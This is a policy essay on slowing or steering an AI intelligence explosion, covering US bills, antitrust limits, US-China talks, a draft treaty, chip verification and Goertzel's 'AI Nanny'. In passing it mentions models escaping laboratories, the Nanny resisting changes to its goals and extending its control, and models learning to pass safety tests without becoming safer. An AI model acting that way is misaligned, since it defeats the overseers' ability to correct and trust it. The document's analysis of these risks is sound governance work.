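FRONTIER has changed since its first version in July 2026. That version would have let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later modifications, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. This threshold is clear, but at the present pace of software progress, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model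 with a tenth of the compute after about 15 months, which would put the new model well below the threshold.

SAFE AI is the only one of the three that directly addresses recursive self-improvement. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require companies to stay within limits on capability growth or development inputs, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The same powers could cover a cap on research compute, since compute is an input to development.

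### Eighteen months before the limits begin

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. In the growth model's worked example, software quality doubles nine times in the 17 months after AI research becomes fully automated. If full automation came on the day the law passed, the limits would begin after nearly 11 doublings, when progress would be almost 20 times as fast as now. If full automation came two years after the law passed, CAISI would have six months between the start of the limits and full automation.

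The worked example may be too fast because it leaves out the time training runs take. Even so, 18 months is longer than the total delay most of the proposed rules would cause. Larsen and Dean expected a research compute cap starting in January 2027 to cause a delay of about a year, and Gould and Bostock expected a 60-day waiting period to cause one of about four months.

Legislation outlined in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary the power to issue emergency halts almost immediately. The power is targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". An intelligence explosion might not meet that description in its early months, because each model might be only somewhat better than the last and the danger would lie in the acceleration. A secretary who waited for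 one plainly dangerous model might act late, but halting a model because research was speeding up would probably bring a legal challenge.

Some delay is reasonable, because CAISI would have to hire staff, write standards and learn to measure the growth it was limiting. But a fixed waiting period would need less preparation, so Congress could impose one from the first day and let CAISI replace it once better measures were ready. Congress would also have to pass the bill, which had one Republican sponsor in December 2026.

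### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law makes it risky for the leading companies to agree on a slowdown without legislation, even if they all want more time. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and a joint promise to hold back better products resembles a cartel's promise to limit output.

A concern for safety may not protect companies from antitrust liability if they agree to a slowdown. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, reasoning that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public and that only Congress can make an exception.

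In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one.

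An antitrust exemption could hurt customers, who benefit when AI companies compete. A few large companies could use a safety agreement to protect their profits or shut out a newcomer. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what current law allows.

A bipartisan bill in Congress, announced in July 2026, would let AI developers share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, with protections against anti-competitive behaviour (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). This might help companies stop a foreign competitor from copying their models. An agreement on how fast to develop new models would go well beyond the bill.

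Companies can still act alone, as Anthropic did when it postponed a training run, and they can ask the government to restrain all of them. A law that binds every company avoids most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey it are not conspiring. It also removes the fear that others will cheat. The antitrust obstacle is therefore much more a reason to prefer legislation to a private agreement than a reason to think a slowdown impossible.

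### What the United States and China have agreed

American legislation would not bind Chinese developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the administration's framework relies on developers' cooperation and leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. Several of the most capable open models are Chinese. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. No government can recall such a model or make its users wait 60 days before applying it to research.

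The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese account called for AI to remain under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this.

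The incident channel could be useful if a model escapes from a laboratory or attacks foreign computers, because one government could explain the incident before the other retaliated. But nothing the two countries announced would slow AI research. Inspectors would also have nothing to measure under a promise to keep AI under human control. An agreement on pace would need to limit a quantity that both sides could check, such as the number of chips or the size of training runs.

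### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The upper limit is strict, at a hundredth of the threshold in the July version of FRONTIER and about a twentieth of the estimated compute behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. People could keep using existing AI systems that the coalition considered safe.

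To enforce the limits, governments would track AI chips and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations. One unmonitored cluster of that size is therefore little threat to the ban on large training runs, but 60 working together could reach the limit in a month.

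Limits on training alone would not be enough, because at the present pace of software progress, a training run of 10²⁴ operations two and a half years from now would achieve as much as a run of 10²⁶ does today. The draft therefore also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. In the growth model, the limits on compute reduce the resources for research, and the research ban is meant to stop A, the quality of software, from rising.

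The research ban would be the hardest part of the agreement for governments to enforce, because a new training method may begin as an idea in one person's head. It would also restrict scientific work and publication far more than a compute cap would. The draft's defenders can reply that the ban need not be perfect, because ideas for better algorithms usually need testing, and a country doing this secretly would have to hide both the researchers and their chips. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but acknowledge that governments lacked the political will for it and that new methods of AI development could weaken it.

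### Deterrence without a treaty

Rival states might restrain each other even without a signed agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run and, if those failed, physically attack data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to try.

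Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the situation between the great powers. They recommend that states make their threats clearer and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Deterrence of this kind does not depend on trust or goodwill, so in that respect it is more robust than a treaty.

For deterrence to work, though, a state has to notice its rival's project in time and be able to stop it. A huge new data centre is easy to see, but a software-driven intelligence explosion could run on chips already spread across many sites, with no construction for a satellite to photograph. Destroying one site would not destroy copies of the model elsewhere. Since both countries will keep improving their AI, neither can be sure which advance would provoke an attack. A government might bomb a harmless project, or wait too long because each step looked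 small.

Deterrence may also make checking harder, because a state that fears sabotage has a reason to hide its data centres or put them underground. But inspections could make deterrence safer. A government that can confirm its rival is keeping to a limit has less reason to attack because of a rumour.

### Counting and finding the chips

Any limit on research compute requires counting chips. New chips are easier to count than most other goods with military value, because only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and track it to its buyer. They would also need access to the Chinese factories that make China's own AI chips.

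Chips are harder to trace after companies sell them. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang denied knowing about it, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed. A treaty could not rely on sales records alone if a manufacturer's count of its own deliveries is in dispute.

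Inspectors would therefore have to look for the chips themselves. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips uses well over 100 megawatts of electricity, about as much as a small city, and gives off nearly all of it as heat. Satellites can photograph the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines. But a group of 16 chips uses only roughly 20 kilowatts, about as much as three electric cars charging at home.

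A chip could also help prove its location. A trusted computer at a known location sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of that computer. The test can confirm that a chip is near the place its owner declared, but if a chip never replies, the test can't show whether it is broken, switched off or in a secret laboratory.

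### Checking what the chips do

A research compute cap also requires inspectors to know how a company uses its chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines six largely independent ways to check. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through programmes that protect whistleblowers. A cheater might defeat one of these checks, but defeating all six would be much harder.

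The monitoring devices would measure physical signs of the kind of work the chips are doing. When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange large amounts of data. Chips that answer customers' questions exchange much less, because each small group can run its own copy of the model. A device on the network cables could record the traffic, and a sensor on the power supply could record changes in electricity use.

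Such patterns suggest what a company is doing but do not prove it. For stronger evidence, the company could keep a sealed log of every job, including the program, its input data and its results. Inspectors would choose some entries at random and rerun them on computers that both sides trusted. If the results did not match, the company would have done something other than what it declared. The network devices would make it hard to leave a job out of the log.

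Companies and governments would worry about secrecy because the log would contain a company's most valuable methods. The trusted computers could do the comparison without showing inspectors the log's contents, and report only whether the job matched its description. This would work only if neither side could tamper with the computers or sneak information out of them, and a hostile state would try hard to do both.

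| What inspectors need to know | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| How many new chips exist | Factory records and inspections | Possible now if governments allow access |
| Where the large data centres are | Satellites, electricity use and purchase records | Possible now |
| Where a particular chip is | Timed replies to coded questions | Simple in principle, but needs protection against tampering |
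| What kind of work the chips do | Network and power monitors | Needs development and testing |
| Whether a declared job is genuine | Running a sample of jobs again | Needs secure equipment that both sides trust |
| Whether a chip's own report is true | Security features inside the chip | Needs years of work to withstand a hostile state |
| Whether there are undeclared projects | Whistleblowers and intelligence services | Possible now, but unreliable |

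In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) found that states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology, even if they did not trust each other. But Baker and colleagues emphasise that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested some of the necessary devices. Governments would have to fund and finish that work before they could rely on it.

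New security features would also take time to spread, because manufacturers have to design them into future chips and customers have to buy those chips. If the world's stock of AI chips tripled every year, chips less than two years old would make up eight-ninths of the total. This fast turnover would help enforce a limit on the largest projects, but the remaining ninth would still be a very large number of chips without the new features.

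### Why small experiments are hard to detect

Random inspections can detect large violations with far fewer checks than small ones. If a fraction f of all chips is used for forbidden work, the chance that n random checks find at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If a country has a million chips and secretly uses 50,000 of them to train a frontier model, f is 5%, and 59 checks give a 95% chance of detection. For the same chance of finding an experiment on 500 chips, inspectors would need about 6,000 checks. They would also have to finish the checks sooner, because a training run lasts months, while an experiment may be over in a day.

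A company that ran 100 such experiments at once would again be using 50,000 chips, and inspectors would soon come across one, but they might not recognise it. A small experiment meant to improve a frontier model can look just like a university project or a routine adjustment to a customer's model. The only difference may be what the researchers plan to do with the result. Rerunning a sample of jobs would show whether the company had described its programs correctly, but not why it ran them.

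Experiments can also take place outside the registered data centres. The 16 chips that need five years to reach the draft treaty's upper limit can complete a run of 10²² operations in 18 days, and nobody would be monitoring them. Baker and colleagues analyse only AI development and deployment on thousands of advanced chips, so their six methods, even combined, are not designed to detect such a run.

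Automated researchers would be harder to monitor because they work by generating text, as a chatbot does when it answers a customer. A monitor that distinguishes training from other uses would count both as the same kind of work, although only one accelerates research. An auditor could compare the amount of text customers paid for with the total the chips produced, but a company might disguise its own research as a customer's. The rule requiring a company to sell most of its compute to customers would then need checks on who those customers were.

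How much this matters depends on whether plentiful research labour can replace large experiments, which could not be determined from the data on AI companies' spending. If progress requires experiments close to frontier scale, a secret project would need thousands of chips, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding it. If small experiments are enough, hidden research could go much further. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's compute could support about 20 million automated researchers. If so, a hidden site with a thousandth of that compute could support 20,000, more than a frontier company employs today. The site would still advance far more slowly than an unrestricted company with the same AI system, so a treaty might delay an intelligence explosion for years even if inspectors missed the site.

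People are often the best source on work that machines cannot detect. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and Western governments learned much of what they know about the secret Soviet programme from scientists who defected. The first defected in 1989, 17 years after countries began to sign the treaty. An AI agreement would need violations to be exposed sooner, and rewards and legal protection might persuade whistleblowers to come forward earlier. A secret project that needs hundreds of researchers would run a serious risk of exposure. Automation weakens this check, because an automated laboratory could do the same work with only a few people knowing about it.

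The monitoring system could become a means of control. If inspectors can switch off chips remotely, whoever commands the inspectors can also shut down a competitor's business or a political opponent's computers. A device that only reports what a chip is doing is less dangerous, though the reports could still expose trade secrets. Baker and colleagues say that verification would need protections against abuse and the concentration of power. One option is to require both countries to approve any shutdown, but then the country breaking the agreement could refuse. Leaving each government to switch off the chips on its own territory avoids foreign control, but if one government failed to act, the other would have to rely on sanctions or the threat of withdrawing from the agreement.

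## Changing the course of the singularity rather than its date

Someone who expects competition to defeat every delay may still hope to influence the outcome. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) placed this hope in the initial conditions that people could still set.

Vinge wanted more work on "intelligence amplification", the use of computers to make people cleverer, without cutting funding for AI. He thought amplification was probably a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, since it starts from a human mind that already works. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, building programs that take guidance from their users as well as giving it, and designing networks that make a group more effective than its members.

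Vinge admitted that the right nudge might be hard to identify, and intelligence amplification shows why. Chatbots and coding agents first made programmers faster, and AI companies used the faster programmers to build better AI, so what had seemed an alternative to recursive self-improvement became its first stage. Vinge had at least foreseen that amplification research and AI research would advance each other.

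Other initial conditions are political. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some arrangements, such as agreements to share power after the explosion, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. One reason is that a country has more to gain from a promise to share while it doesn't yet know whether it will win. They also recommend removing rules that would keep governments from using advanced AI tools, and starting early on the design of slow-moving institutions. None of these measures would change the date of an intelligence explosion.

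### The order of two inventions

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. But he believed people could affect how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. In biology, for example, governments would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as they could.

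An example with invented numbers shows why the order in which technologies appear can matter more than the dates. Suppose a method for making a deadly virus appears in 2030, and a vaccine against all such viruses appears in 2035. In each year between the two, there is a 10% chance that someone releases the virus. The chance of a release during those five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If both inventions appear ten years later, the chance is still 41%. If the vaccine appears in 2030 and the method for making the virus in 2035, there are no unprotected years.

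Developing the vaccine two years sooner would reduce the risk to 27%, and so would delaying the virus by two years. A government that cannot stop anyone from working on the virus can therefore get the same benefit by paying to develop the vaccine sooner.

Bostrom doubted bans most for technologies that need no rare materials or large factories, and frontier AI is not one of these. He also accepted that a ban that is sometimes broken is good enough for some technologies, such as chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for one where a single violation could be fatal.

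The principle is harder to apply to AI, because AI could be either the danger or the protection. In 2002, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could help build defences against dangerous nanomachines, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Since people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, he thought it was better to face them early.

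Like Carlsmith's calculation, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) weighs another year of safety research against the other dangers people face in the meantime. It concludes that delaying AI by a year could reduce the total risk even if nobody delays other dangerous technologies, but that waiting for centuries would probably be unwise, because somebody might build one of those technologies, such as self-replicating nanomachines.

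The two arguments are compatible, because the right sequence may be AI safety methods first, then superintelligence, then nanotechnology. But a government can control the interval between the first two only by speeding up safety research or slowing AI, and nobody knows how long the safety research will take.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubted that governments could manage such a sequence. Kurzweil had rejected broad bans in favour of narrow ones. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) replied that regulators were too slow and unsophisticated to enforce even narrow bans. He suggested building an AI system, the "AI Nanny", to do it. It would hold back the singularity while people worked out what kind they wanted, and would then give up its power. Goertzel developed the proposal in a journal article the following year.

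The Nanny would be more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people are more intelligent than apes. It would have access to surveillance systems around the world and control a huge number of robots. Its designers would give it these goals and restrictions:

- It would be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence.
- It would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
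- It would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity.
- It would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its ability to do its job.
- It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
- It would listen to thoughtful people who suggested that it was misinterpreting its goals.

Goertzel's argument has five premises. Nobody can practically halt technological progress. Small groups will be able to do more and more damage with fewer resources. People will become less able to monitor what others are developing. A Nanny would be significantly easier to build than a system that would reliably produce a good singularity. And a permanent or very long halt to new technology would be undesirable, which is why the Nanny has to give up control.

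Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of the group that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that building a Nanny safely would require solving most of the original problem. The Nanny's goals illustrate this. To avoid actions that most people would oppose, the system must predict the considered judgement of billions of people about events that have never happened. To abolish scarcity without doing harm, it must have a correct account of what counts as harm. Designing a superintelligence with no time limit raises the same problems.

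Goertzel had already heard a stronger objection, that the Nanny would be harder to build than a safe self-improving AI, and he found it "wholly implausible". He has a point, because one of the hardest parts of building a safe self-improving AI is making it keep its goals through many redesigns, and the Nanny would hardly redesign itself at all.

But the same restriction makes mistakes harder to correct. If the designers specified a goal badly, the Nanny would resist changing it, and the instruction to listen to critics would help only if they had specified that instruction well. Goertzel acknowledged the danger, but answered only "Oops" when he imagined someone discovering a fatal flaw just after the Nanny took over.

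He was more confident that the Nanny would not seek power for itself. In his view, the usual argument that AI systems will seek power applies to systems that compete with equals, and the Nanny would have no equals. However, his own specification requires the Nanny to prevent any technology from interfering with its work, which gives it a reason to extend its control whenever it is unsure what people are building.

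Timing is also a problem. A system far more intelligent than people could presumably do AI research, so by the time anyone could build the Nanny, an intelligence explosion might already be possible. The Nanny's builders would need a large enough lead to finish, test and install it worldwide before a rival started such an explosion. A project with that lead could use the time for safety research instead and would not have to give a machine control of the world.

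The third premise also looks weaker for AI than it did in 2011. Inspectors can count chips and find large data centres without superhuman help, though they may miss small experiments. Goertzel asked critics for a less odious alternative that was still moderately realistic. A treaty that people enforce and can amend is a reasonable candidate.

### Starting earlier to lower the peak

MacAskill and Moorhouse also aim for a better course, but their idea is to start an intelligence explosion earlier, whereas a pause would delay it. They want technological change to have a lower peak speed because people cannot speed up along with it. Robert F. Kennedy, for example, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban Missile Crisis, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

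An earlier explosion could be slower for two reasons. Companies would have fewer chips on which to run automated researchers. And if better software brought the date forward, people would already have made some of the improvements that automated researchers would otherwise find within weeks.

The growth model gives a rough size for the effect. Suppose chips triple every year, software doubles in quality every 4.5 months, and software could improve by nine more doublings after the date when AI research would normally become fully automated. Now suppose that shortly before that date, researchers discover methods that suddenly make software eight times as efficient. Full automation then arrives about eight months early, when companies have less than half the chips they would have had on the original date. The table compares the resulting explosions, with λ at the worked example's value of 1.40.

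| | Original start | Start eight months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Length, if the number of chips is fixed from the start | 17 months | 37 months |
| Top speed, if the number of chips is fixed | 11 times today's pace | 4 times today's pace |
| Length, if chips keep tripling every year | 9 months | 14 months |
| Top speed, if chips keep tripling | 37 times today's pace | 22 times today's pace |

If the number of chips is fixed, the early start makes the explosion take more than twice as long and end about 11 months later. If chips keep tripling, the top speed still falls by about 40%, but the explosion ends four months sooner, so society has more time during the explosion but less time overall. The proposal therefore depends heavily on a limit on chips, which its supporters would have to arrange separately.

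The benefit of a slower explosion also depends on people using the extra months well. They would probably have useful advice from AI systems during that time, which they would not have during a longer wait beforehand. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) suggests that slower growth also gives people time to build institutions and develop safety measures. Its model allows for harms that become harder to reduce once a technology operates on a large scale.

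The benefit of slowing AI development is much less clear if the main danger is losing control of AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having a model in use from the danger of building a more capable one. The first adds up month by month, while the second depends on how far capabilities advance, not how fast. Taking longer to make the same advance therefore adds to the first danger and leaves the second unchanged. The delay makes people safer only if researchers use it to learn how to make the models safer.

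Starting earlier conflicts with a pause, because governments or companies would have to speed up the research that a pause would stop. A pause could also raise the peak if companies stockpiled chips in the meantime, which is the overhang described earlier. A government could still combine the two by allowing an early start and then slowing development once AI systems were good enough to help with safety research. But it would have to be sure that it could slow development at that point. AI companies profit from moving quickly, so they have a reason to accept the early start and resist the slowdown.

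Limiting chip production fits both policies, because having fewer chips at the start of the explosion would make it slower whether it came early or late. The limit is therefore useful to someone who cannot decide between the two.

### Taxes, grants and prizes

Governments already steer technology without banning it, and economists have studied how much steering is possible. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask how to guide innovation so that it creates better-paid work. They study wages, not AI safety, but a government that wanted safer research would face a similar problem, because companies choose the most profitable technology and may ignore its effects on others.

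In an earlier draft, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) describe a company that adjusts its technology until a further change would add nothing to output. If the government charges $10 for each additional unit of automation, the company stops sooner, when one more unit would add only $10 to output. The best tax depends on which workers the technology helps or harms, by how much, and how poor they are. A technology that helps poor workers would get a subsidy instead.

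A government that could redistribute income at no cost would not need such a tax, because it could let companies choose the most productive technology and then compensate the losers. Steering is therefore most useful where social safety nets are inefficient. In the 2026 version, the benefits of steering rise at first as technology reduces the value of labour, but past a certain point they decline, and redistribution becomes the better policy.

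The case for steering research in advance is stronger for safety than for wages, because redistribution afterwards cannot compensate people whom an AI system has killed. Steering for safety is also harder in practice. Korinek and Stiglitz assume that the government can tax the characteristic of the technology that matters. A tax office can count chips or measure computing time, but it cannot tell from an experiment how much danger the result will add.

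Even when a government labels an invention accurately, it can misjudge the invention's effects. Korinek and Stiglitz find that, in the more realistic case where labour and capital complement each other, a government that wants higher wages should support inventions that make capital more productive rather than those that make workers more productive, because the former make labour scarcer and more valuable. Steering AI towards safety could also have unexpected effects, as Vinge's support for intelligence amplification did.

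Directing public research funding requires less precision than setting a tax. INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article on the same research, proposes that funders consider the likely effect on workers when they judge AI projects, and perhaps require applicants to assess it. Funders could treat effects on safety the same way. They would have little influence on research that companies pay for themselves, which includes most work on frontier models, but they could pay for work that companies neglect, such as the monitoring devices that a treaty would need.

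A prize spares the government from having to guess who will succeed, but the government must still define success. It could, for example, offer a prize for a network monitor that detects hidden training runs and resists a team of professional saboteurs. It could not yet write the rules of a prize for making superintelligence safe, because no judge would know how to test an entry.

### Reserving compute for safety

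Some of the compute rules described earlier also steer research. One is a minimum share of compute for safety research, which Gan calls a safety floor when it comes out of the compute that serves customers. This minimum doesn't change when each new capability arrives, only how dangerous it is.

Gan uses an example to show how much depends on the productivity of safety research, which is unknown. A company working at full speed needs 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The figures, including a 75% chance of catastrophe, come from judgements by the AI Futures Project. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk near 1% and to delay development by no more than a year, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead.

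Without new safety methods, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as this limit allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If the company put all its compute into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole task would take about 17 months. The company has 30 months, including the permitted delay, so it could succeed. But if safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the task would take more than 34 months, and the company could not keep both promises however it divided its compute.

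A compute floor gives the regulator a predictable timetable but leaves the risk uncertain. Setting a limit on risk instead would make the risk predictable, if anyone can measure it, but could cause a very long delay.

Gan also describes a plan that gives safety research a head start. The company first puts all its compute into safety, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. In the example, compute quadruples every year, so a company that waited a year could follow that path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use much of the rest for more safety research. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers would lose about 13% of the value of the company's services over five years.

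This is a large improvement for a delay of at most a year, but it comes more from changing the order of research than from the delay. A year's halt in which the company used all its compute to serve customers would produce no safety knowledge. The plan also relies on the growth in chips that would undermine an early start. After the wait, the company would have enough compute to advance much faster than it originally would have, so the regulator would need to keep the share of compute used for capability research low for the whole period.

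### When safety research also speeds up AI

The main objection to all of these methods is that nobody can separate safety research from capability research. The mathematician John von Neumann made the general argument in 1955, in an essay discussed in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). He thought the parts of science and technology were too intertwined for anyone to suppress only the harmful ones. He wrote that any division into useful and harmful subjects "would probably diffuse into nothing in a decade".

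A well-known example from AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped to develop. People compare a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The method made language models more helpful and less offensive, but it also made chatbots a commercial success, which attracted enormous investment in more capable models.

Steering requires only that some projects help safety more than they help capabilities, not that the two be cleanly separated. Suppose a dangerous capability is 24 months away and the method for controlling it is 30 months away. A research programme brings the method forward by eight months but also brings the capability forward by three. The method now arrives in month 22 and the capability in month 21, so the unprotected period shrinks from six months to one. If the programme brought both forward by eight months,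 the unprotected period would still last six months, and society would have less time for all other preparation.

Funders would therefore do best to support work that does little to advance capabilities. Likely candidates are better security against theft, tests for dangerous behaviour and devices for checking compliance with a treaty. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably are more doubtful, because customers will pay for that improvement and so companies have a reason to develop them anyway.

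Von Neumann's estimate of a decade also leaves some hope, because even a few years of partial separation between useful and harmful research may be long enough to get a safety method ready before the capability it is meant to control. But an intelligence explosion could shorten those years to months, and new safety methods would then start to advance capabilities much sooner.

Automation could also shift research away from safety. AI systems help most with work that is easy to check, but it is often hard to tell whether a model has become safer or has only learned to pass the test. If automated researchers speed up capability work fivefold and safety work only twofold, safety research will fall further behind each month under a fixed division of compute. Safety's share of compute may therefore have to grow as the explosion proceeds, even if it is adequate at the start.

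## The case for waiting until early systems can be observed

Some people who take the singularity seriously think it is too early to regulate it. They argue that nobody knows how a self-improving machine would work, so rules written now would target the wrong thing. They want governments to let researchers build early versions, watch what those systems do, and then regulate the dangers that appear. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports two common reasons for postponing AI policy, that the technology was still at an early stage and that a misguided policy could hold back its benefits. The paper adds that a good deal of policy already applied to AI in practice, so waiting meant keeping the existing rules.

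### Rules for a machine that nobody has built

In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) argue that no one can guarantee in theory the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can handle situations their designers did not foresee. They were replying to proposals to slow or stop AGI research until theorists could provide such a guarantee. A general system has to learn from experience, so its behaviour depends on what happens to it as well as on its design. Even someone with the full source code could not predict what it would do in the long run. Until people can study running systems, any proposal about their safety rests on "weak conjecture".

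Bieger and colleagues think these studies would be fairly safe because the first AGI would start out like a baby, with no experience and only the resources its makers gave it. It could not yet charm its keepers or hide how intelligent it was. They think observers could easily tell if it was radically improving itself, acquiring computers or learning about warfare. Even in the most extreme predictions, a system does not go from harmless to threatening humanity in a single step, so the keepers would have a chance to intervene. In their view, the keepers should let the system develop only as far as they are comfortable with, and use what they observe to make the design safer.

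Ben Goertzel, who proposed the AI Nanny, held a similar view. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) hoped that progress would be slow enough for researchers to revise their ideas at each stage using new data. They also explained that an early ban would be hard to write because the software that might lead to AGI looks much like any other software. They asked how intelligent a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before a government banned it. A dozen experts had recently met to devise tests of progress towards AGI without reaching a definite conclusion.

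In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel said that his system, OpenCog, would begin as a "childlike mind" and that teaching it would matter as much as programming it. He would not make confident claims about machines far more intelligent than people because too much was unknown. He also complained that researchers who expected almost any AGI to kill everyone had never written out a rigorous argument. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute Goertzel was criticising, agreed that it should have published a formal case for its main positions years earlier.

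Later events support part of this argument. A law written in 2012 to control childlike minds would have had little to do with the language models that companies later built. But the people who recommended waiting also misjudged the technology. Bieger and colleagues warned that an AI could acquire vast knowledge once it could read and had access to the internet, and they wanted its keepers to prevent such sudden gains. Companies now train models on a large part of the internet's text before anyone uses them, so there is no long period when the systems know very little and people can decide what to teach them.

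Their argument also depends on somebody being able to stop development. A single careful laboratory could develop its system only as far as it was comfortable with, but a company with several close competitors might keep going. Then the government would need to already have the power to halt development when it began observing.

Bieger and colleagues object to halting research to wait for a proof they believe will never come, but they don't oppose regulation itself. They want researchers to work responsibly and in the laboratory, so a law requiring companies to confine and monitor their early systems would fit their position well. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), the survey Bieger and colleagues cite for the proposals to slow research, lists both regulation and confinement among the most promising responses for the medium term.

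### Amodei's condition for slowing down

In 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Dario Amodei of Anthropic used to oppose a slowdown. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cheating, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

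Amodei thinks this has changed and calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He hopes for an extra year or two, which he believes researchers could use to greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

He argues for slowing down once existing systems are enough like the dangerous ones that studying them would make later systems safer. He says existing systems did not meet this condition in 2023 but do now. Someone who accepts the case for observing early systems may therefore have to support a slowdown in 2026, because those systems now exist and observing them takes time.

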